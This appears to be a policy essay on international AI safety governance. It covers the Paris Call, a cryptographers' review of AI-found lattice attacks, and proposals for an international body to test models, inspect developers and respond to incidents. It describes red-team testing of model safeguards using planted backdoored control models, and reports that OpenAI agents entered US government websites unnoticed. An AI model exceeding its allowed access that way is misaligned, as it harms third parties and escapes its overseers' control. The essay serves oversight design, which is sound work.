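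The text also covers shutdown mechanisms, warnings about serious incidents and confidential channels for whistleblowers. The whistleblower channels may matter most for borrowed judgement, because an employee can reveal that evaluators never saw the important evidence. Governments promised to offer these channels but set no deadline.

The French presidency, which hosted the meeting, published the text under a more modest title, *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026). *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the text lacked a means of enforcement. This seems right, since the text contains no penalty for a company that breaks its promises.

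### Fourteen days to review an attack on encryption

Later that month, outsiders had a much better chance to check an AI company's findings. An unreleased Anthropic model had produced results about lattice cryptography, which protects data with hard mathematical problems about regular grids of points in many dimensions. Two American standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, use it to resist attacks by future quantum computers. A serious weakness in lattice cryptography would have affected governments, banks and most of the internet.

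Anthropic shared the results on 16 November with several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group, which published its assessment on 30 November. Ethereum Foundation researcher Justin Drake said two researchers at the Swiss university EPFL started the effort to coordinate AI companies, academics and the US standards agency (cited in Basis Desk, *Anthropic Delayed Lattice Papers Twice, Justin Drake Says*, 2026). About 20 specialists met at MIT, and Anthropic then sent them roughly 26 results.

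Academics seem to have chosen the reviewers in the Cryptography Incident Review Group, while Anthropic chose what to send them. The group lists 21 members, who serve in a personal capacity, and gives no information about funding or pay. Steve Weis, an Anthropic employee, announced the group but said it was independent of the company. *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* (Otto, 2026) reports that the group's website did not explain how the group picked incidents or whether it had any formal authority.

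The most important result was a faster attack for quantum computers on "structured" lattices, the kind the two standards use. Leaving out less important factors, its running time is

n^(poly(k) · log n)

Here n is the size of each structured component, k is the number of components, and poly(k) is a polynomial in k. For a fixed k, the expression grows far more slowly than an exponential as n increases. But the two standards keep n at 256 and increase k for more security, so they avoid the growth in n that would help the attack most.

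The attack is currently useless against the new standards. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimates that breaking even their smallest versions would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations. For comparison, the observable universe contains roughly 2^266 atoms. The reviewers expected the attack to improve soon, but advised organizations to keep moving to the new standards because a quantum computer could break older systems with far less effort.

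Two weeks were enough partly because mathematics is unusually easy to check. Anthropic supplied proofs that a computer could verify, and a cryptographer can follow an argument without access to the company's model. The reviewers could therefore spend their time on what the results meant in practice, and they used AI models to improve the attack and estimate its cost. METR had more than five times as long but could not give readers a way to check its answer.

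At least four of the cryptographers on the panel list ties to companies, and one, Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM, helped design both standards, so the panel might have wanted to play down an attack on its members' work. But it urged standards bodies to prioritize systems based on different designs, even less efficient ones, which suggests it was not protecting its members' designs. The US standards agency also assessed the results and said on 3 December that it remained confident in its standards.

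The review relied on Anthropic's word for one piece of evidence. The company said it had found no better attack by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, and no better quantum attack on unstructured ones. The reviewers counted this, together with new proofs, as evidence that unstructured systems are safe. Unlike a proof of an attack, which anyone can check, a failure to find one means little unless others know how hard the company tried. The reviewers therefore asked AI companies to report what they had attempted, which systems they had failed to break and how much effort they had made.

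Secrecy also proved difficult. Anthropic postponed publication from 25 to 27 November and then to the 30th, while rumours spread online that an AI company had broken common encryption. Drake blamed accidental leaks and thought that too many people had been involved and had used ordinary office software instead of encrypted messages. A larger panel is more likely to notice a mistake but also more likely to leak. When the IAEA had to examine Libya's weapon documents, it relied on two inspectors and accepted a greater risk of missing a mistake.

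On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found weaknesses in other cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first and consulted it about what to disclose and when. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the Americans had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. The companies named no algorithms and kept their methods secret, which gives defenders time to replace the affected systems. Until they publish more, independent cryptographers cannot check whether the danger is as limited as the companies say.

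## Matching arrangements to the tasks of an international AI safety body

On 21 September 2026 the leaders of Norway and Finland called on UN member states to explore creating an international institution for AI. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) describes a body that could set standards, "enable verification" and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. It also calls for companies to accept mandatory testing before release and for governments to share reports of serious safety incidents.

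Twenty-two leaders and ministers had signed the call at its launch, representing the European Commission and 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) noted the next day that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were missing. France appears to have joined soon afterwards, and *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer* (Komaitis, 2026) put the total at more than 30 countries by mid-October. The United States and China, home to nearly all frontier developers, still seem not to have signed.

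The call leaves open who would do the work. It includes "qualified evaluators" with "sufficient access", but does not specify who decides whether an evaluator is qualified, who pays them or what they may see. "Enable verification" could mean that the institution has its own inspectors, or only that it approves other people's. The call also does not specify who decides that a model has crossed a threshold. This may be the most important gap, because whoever makes that judgement determines whether the world's governments convene. In 2026, Anthropic and METR disagreed about whether Anthropic might already have crossed one of its own thresholds, although both had seen the company's data.

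Britain has a parallel plan. On 30 November its prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact", to be ready during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
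- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves good purposes, such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

All the countries that Stanciuc listed as missing belong to the G20, so the G20 is a good place to win them over. But it works by consensus, so any of them could block an agreement. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs the support of both the United States and China.

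The British plan is clearer about where expertise would come from, at least at first. The AI Security Institute will publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Burnham also offered the institute's skills to other countries, and to companies that want independent evaluations. This would give Britain a role like that of the United States in nuclear safeguards, where the Americans supply much of the expertise and so have a good deal of influence. But Britain will seek international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Until then, the institute will presumably keep testing models only with the companies' permission.

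### What the main proposals say about expertise

Lewis Ho and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, described four possible bodies:

| Body | Job | Main source of expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Build expert agreement on opportunities and risks | Outside scientists, as at the IPCC |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set standards, help states apply them and perhaps monitor compliance | Largely open |
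| Frontier AI Collaborative | Spread access to advanced AI | Companies, in partnership with governments |
| AI Safety Project | Do safety research on a large scale | Leading researchers, with computing power and access to models |

Only the AI Safety Project would try to gather the rare experts in one place. Ho and colleagues warned that it might draw safety researchers away from the companies building the models, where their work could be most useful. Ho and some co-authors worked at Google DeepMind, and another at OpenAI, so even this early plan for outside institutions depended partly on company expertise.

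*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes an International AI Organization, modelled partly on ICAO, that would certify countries rather than companies. Each country would regulate its own developers, and the organization would check that it did so properly. Other states could refuse to import goods made with AI from an uncertified country, or to sell it AI chips. The organization's auditors would not need as much secret knowledge as people who inspect companies directly. But every country with a frontier developer would need a skilled regulator, so the scheme would move much of the shortage of experts to national governments.

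In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposed an International AI Agency that would monitor individual companies and data centres. The agency would grow in stages. National institutes would first test models and share their methods, and governments would turn the best methods into common standards. The agency would then compare companies' promises with the institutes' findings, and eventually send auditors into data centres. Under a companion agreement, only countries that accepted the agency's safeguards could import the most advanced chips.

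Some of the monitoring would need few people. In one scheme Belfield describes, an auditor sends coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but not what it is computing.

Belfield says much more about chips than about who would employ the inspectors. He expects the institutes to specialize and cites a British-American plan to exchange staff, so the agency would at first depend almost entirely on borrowed judgement. He also wants it to promote AI and share its benefits, as the IAEA does with nuclear energy. That would attract poorer countries, but the agency would have a reason not to offend AI companies, because it would need them to donate access to their models. A separate body should probably handle sharing the benefits.

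Komaitis argues for a network of AI institutes instead of a single overseer, and uses the internet as his example. After the Morris worm disrupted much of the internet in 1988, governments, companies and universities set up their own incident-response teams. In 1990 some of these teams formed an association, FIRST, to exchange information across borders. Komaitis wants AI institutes to work the same way, with common standards, secure channels for sensitive findings, accreditation and controlled access to models. In such a network, a researcher in Nairobi might notice a problem with a local language or public service that an evaluator in Silicon Valley would miss.

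Komaitis makes a good argument against putting every expert in one organization. But someone must decide which institutes to accredit and persuade companies to admit them, and he concedes that AI is far more concentrated than the internet was. The OPCW already combines a network of laboratories in 24 countries with a central authority that tests them and can suspend them. Komaitis's network would probably need a small central body like this, so his position is closer to his opponents' than his paper's title suggests.

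*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh et al., 2025), a proposal from Chinese institutions, sets out a system centred on the UN and draws lessons from the IAEA, the IPCC, the World Trade Organization and the WHO. Its passage on the IAEA praises the agency's mix of inspections and technical help but does not discuss who employs the inspectors. The contributors included people from Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and the AI developer MiniMax.

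### How far the nuclear analogy holds

Politicians, academics and companies began calling for an "IAEA for AI" in 2023. Some critics object that governments agreed on the nuclear danger when they founded the IAEA in 1957, but do not agree on the danger from AI. Belfield replies that the leading states already accept that frontier AI could threaten national security, and that testing will show how serious the threat is. This is fair, but states that agree about a danger can still disagree about who should police it. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reports that the United States sees no need for global controls, while China is not opposed to international oversight within the UN.

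Belfield argues that building a frontier model takes a huge and visible physical plant. This is his answer to another criticism, that inspectors can count and weigh uranium whereas AI is only software. He expected the largest training runs of 2030 to use 5 gigawatts of power and tens of millions of chips. He also notes that many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three companies, while each of the nuclear goods under export control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

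The reply works for training but not for what comes afterwards, because a thief can copy a finished model but not a bomb. Belfield also says his plan would be much less effective if better algorithms let developers use less computing power. That now looks like a serious problem, since algorithms have quickly become more efficient. Counting chips would still help, but it cannot replace testing the models.

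A third complaint is that the IAEA has failed. Belfield disagrees, noting that the agency's first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors and that most countries now accept intrusive inspections. The record supports him in part. The agency found signs that North Korea had hidden plutonium, but before 1991 it missed most of Iraq's nuclear programme because it inspected only the sites Iraq had declared. An AI agency that tested only the models companies chose to declare could make the same mistake.

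The analogy has a more basic weakness as a guide to borrowing experts. Two laboratories can measure enrichment separately and compare numbers, but "dangerous capability" is not a number of that kind, and the institutes' joint tests showed that small changes in method can alter the result. Nuclear secrets also belong mostly to governments, which sign treaties and can lend people who know those secrets, whereas an AI safety body would have to borrow knowledge from companies that have signed no treaty.

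### Assessing the science

The IPCC's model of expert authorship suits this task, with two changes. The authors should decide the final text, because line-by-line approval would take too long, and they should publish short updates between full reports. The International AI Safety Report already works much like this.

*The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Hadrien Pouget, Claire Dennis and colleagues, Carnegie Endowment, 2024) proposed dividing the work between two reports. The UN would lead a broad one on AI's opportunities and risks, in which all countries could take part. Independent scientists would write a narrower one on the risks of advanced AI. The paper is right that it is hard for one panel to be both widely representative and quick. Governments have since ended up with a similar arrangement, in the UN's scientific panel and the Safety Report.

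To work well, the scientific report needs a paid secretariat outside any institute whose tests the report assesses. Its authors should be able to read unpublished test results in confidence, state a conclusion, and tell readers when that conclusion depends on evidence the authors cannot publish. Company scientists can correct errors through public review comments without writing the text.

The strongest objection is that the scientific report will still be based mostly on what companies choose to reveal. More authors or better procedures will not solve this. The report will be only as good as the evidence from testing and inspection, so governments should not treat it as a substitute for either.

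### Setting standards

The ozone panel is the best precedent here. Governments would first set a limit, for example that no company may release a model that gives a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon. Technical committees would then answer narrow questions, such as whether a particular safeguard stops that help and how often it blocks legitimate research. Engineers from individual companies could sit on the committees, but trade associations could not.

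The committees also need members whose employers gain from strict standards. Such employers might include insurers, banks and hospitals that would suffer from an AI-assisted attack, and security firms that sell protection against one. A developer with unusually good safeguards might also want a rule that its rivals would struggle to meet.

These interests would probably not be strong enough. A bank cannot examine the training of a model it rents, whereas an electronics company could test a new solvent in its own factory. All the leading developers might also prefer a loose standard, as the aircraft makers did. The body would therefore have to pay some specialists with no stake in any developer and give them the same data that company engineers have.

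Britain's plan to draft the first standards would be quick, and its institute has tested more frontier models than most. But the institute depends on companies for access to their models and on ministers for money, and those ministers may want the same companies to invest in Britain. Other countries should at least be able to see the evidence behind the draft, including any advice from companies.

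### Testing models

National institutes could do most of the testing, as member-state laboratories do for the OPCW and the IAEA. The body would approve institutes through open examinations on models that anyone can download. It would then hide control models among the real ones that approved institutes test.

The body needs staff who can build good controls, and enough institutes that it can replace one. If it uses two institutes and a government withdraws one halfway through a test, nobody is left to check the other, so it should have at least a third in reserve. The two institutes running a test also need the same access to the model, on terms the company cannot change after seeing an early result.

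The main objection is that national institutes depend on their governments and on the companies that give them access. An institute might go easy on a national champion or be harsh on a foreign rival.

Using two institutes helps only if these pressures differ, so it would be better to pair institutes whose governments distrust each other than institutes from close allies. Even sharing good practice can make institutes' judgements less independent. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says that the two countries' AI bodies will exchange testing methods and knowledge of risks, subject to available resources. Norway will probably learn faster as a result, but if it adopts Britain's methods, it may also miss the same problems Britain does.

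### Inspecting developers

Testing a model cannot show whether its developer has secretly trained another one or whether it ignores its own safety rules. Inspectors have to read internal records and interview staff. The body should employ these inspectors itself, as UNMOVIC did, and keep a roster of outside specialists whom it trains in advance and puts on its own contracts. Inspectors should sell any shares in AI companies and wait before taking a job with one.

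The body may not need many inspectors. METR spent about 27 person-weeks on one difficult question at one company, and Belfield thinks regulators could concentrate on 5 to 10 companies. If the body examined five such questions at each of ten companies twice a year, it would need 2,700 person-weeks a year, or about 60 people working 45 weeks each. Paying each of them $500,000 a year would cost $30 million, less than a fifth of what the IAEA spent on safeguards from its regular budget in 2022.

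This rough estimate leaves out travel, computing, support staff and the company shares that an inspector would have to give up. Still, it suggests that governments could easily afford competitive salaries. The UN pay scale is the bigger obstacle, so the founders should probably keep the body outside the UN common system.

A harder problem is that inspectors learn secrets. An American company will fear that a foreign inspector may take its training methods home, and what happened to UNSCOM shows the fear is reasonable. Using two cleared inspectors from different countries, as the IAEA did in Libya, could limit the risk. The company could keep its methods out of the public report but should not be able to hide them from a second inspector who repeats the work.

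If states will not accept this, Trager and colleagues' scheme is the fallback. Auditors on loan from national regulators could check other countries' regulators, as they do for ICAO. But the scheme needs national regulators to audit, and an international auditor would currently find very little to examine in the United States. On 29 September 2026, American AI executives signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. According to *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (Görgen 2026), it leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the power to receive reports or impose sanctions.

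### Responding to incidents

When an AI system causes serious harm, the body needs advice within days. It could copy the WHO's emergency committees, in which experts advise and one named official decides. The body should put experts on a roster and check their declarations of interests in advance, so that it doesn't have to search for specialists during the crisis. Komaitis's network would complement the committee, because the institute nearest to the problem could start work immediately and warn the others.

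The arrangement depends on prompt reporting, which is requested in both the September call and the Manchester Compact. The roster also needs rules on secrecy. The cryptographers who reviewed Anthropic's results in November worked quickly, but rumours spread before they had finished.

Companies can report only what they notice. Görgen describes how OpenAI's agents got into websites of the US Commerce Department and the US financial markets regulator in the middle of 2026. OpenAI did not notice at first and confirmed it publicly only in September. Even when a developer reports promptly, it still has the logs and employs most of the people who can interpret them. The body would need the right to have those logs preserved. It would also need institutes that can try to reproduce the failure on their own copy of the system.

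### An illustration: four weeks to judge a new model

This case and its numbers are invented. A company tells the body that its new model crossed an agreed threshold by breaking into a well-defended network without human help in the company's own tests. The company has added safeguards that should make the model refuse such work, and wants to release it in four weeks. The body has a legal right to test the model and has approved two suitable institutes in different countries.

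| Week | Permanent staff | The two institutes | The company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Write the question and define failure; prepare control models | Assemble their teams | Gives access and hosts the models |
| 2–3 | Keep a record of all questions and answers | Test separately, without contact | Engineers answer questions in writing |
| 4 | Identify the controls, compare results and sign the finding | Explain their results and record any dissent | Corrects factual errors, without a vote |

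The staff ask whether a skilled tester, given 200 hours, can get past the safeguards and make the model complete such an attack on a simulated network. They settle the wording of this question before testing starts, so that neither the company nor a government can change it after seeing the result.

Each institute receives six versions of the model under code names. Two are unaltered copies, which let the staff see whether an institute gives the same answer twice. The other four are controls, which the staff have retrained to contain a known weakness, such as obeying any request that includes a certain phrase. The controls have to be copies of the new model because testers would easily recognize an older or weaker one. Testing each version for 200 hours takes 1,200 hours in total, or 15 people working full-time for two weeks, and two thirds of that time goes to the controls.

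Suppose that each institute finds three of the four planted weaknesses, and neither gets past the safeguards of the real model. The staff estimate that an institute finds a hidden weakness about 75 percent of the time. Before the tests, they thought there was a 20 percent chance that the safeguards had a serious weakness. If the institutes' misses are independent, the chance that both miss a real weakness is 0.25 × 0.25, or 0.0625. The remaining risk is then

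0.2 × 0.0625 ÷ (0.2 × 0.0625 + 0.8) ≈ 1.5%

If the institutes have the same blind spots, the second adds nothing and the remaining risk is about 6 percent. The staff can get a hint about whether the blind spots are shared by checking whether both institutes missed the same planted weakness. They should also allow for luck, since an institute that on average finds only half of all weaknesses would still find at least three out of four planted ones 31 percent of the time. If both institutes were that poor and had the same blind spots, the risk would be 11 percent.

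The staff should therefore sign a finding that the institutes found no way past the safeguards, and that the remaining risk is probably between 1 and 11 percent. This range may be too low, because a planted weakness may be easier to find than an accidental one. The calculation also assumes that the institutes raise no false alarms, which is reasonable because the staff can repeat any successful attack themselves. Governments would then have to decide whether they can accept the remaining risk.

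### If a company or a major state refuses

The four-week test cannot go ahead if the company refuses access and no government compels it. The body could publish the refusal, as ICAO does when a state will not sign an audit agreement, and the European Commission could use its legal powers if the company sells the model in Europe. But the company could keep the model for internal use. The September call is for testing before deployment, so a developer might argue that a model it never releases needs no test, even if thousands of its employees and automated agents use it.

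A company is more likely to cooperate only in part. It could limit the testers' hours, refuse to let them retrain copies of the model, or release a different version from the one tested. The testers could record a digital fingerprint of the model to detect a substitution, but developers update their models often and would object to a four-week test each time, so the body would need a rule on how large a change requires a new test.

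Refusal by the United States would be much worse, because it could stop several leading companies from taking part. The usual penalties would not work either. Belfield's plan would deny chips to uncooperative countries, but American companies design most of the best AI chips and the US government leads the controls on exporting them. Trager and colleagues' import restrictions would require other countries to give up American software that their businesses depend on, which few governments would do over one missed test.

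The companies' leaders may be more willing than their government. *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a plan in July 2026 that supported independent testing and a body led by the United States, though they disagreed about Washington's role. Such a body would probably get better access than one the American government opposed, but China would have little reason to trust its findings.

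If China stayed out, institutes elsewhere could still test the many Chinese models that anyone can download, but only after release, when nobody can recall the copies. They would learn nothing about models that Chinese companies keep to themselves. American companies could then complain that only they had to wait four weeks.

China prefers oversight through the UN, and the United States voted against even the UN's scientific panel, so the world may end up with two separate testing systems. The two sides could still exchange control models with known weaknesses, built from freely available models so that they reveal no company's secrets. Each side could then check whether the other's institutes find those weaknesses, even if neither gives the other access to its best models.
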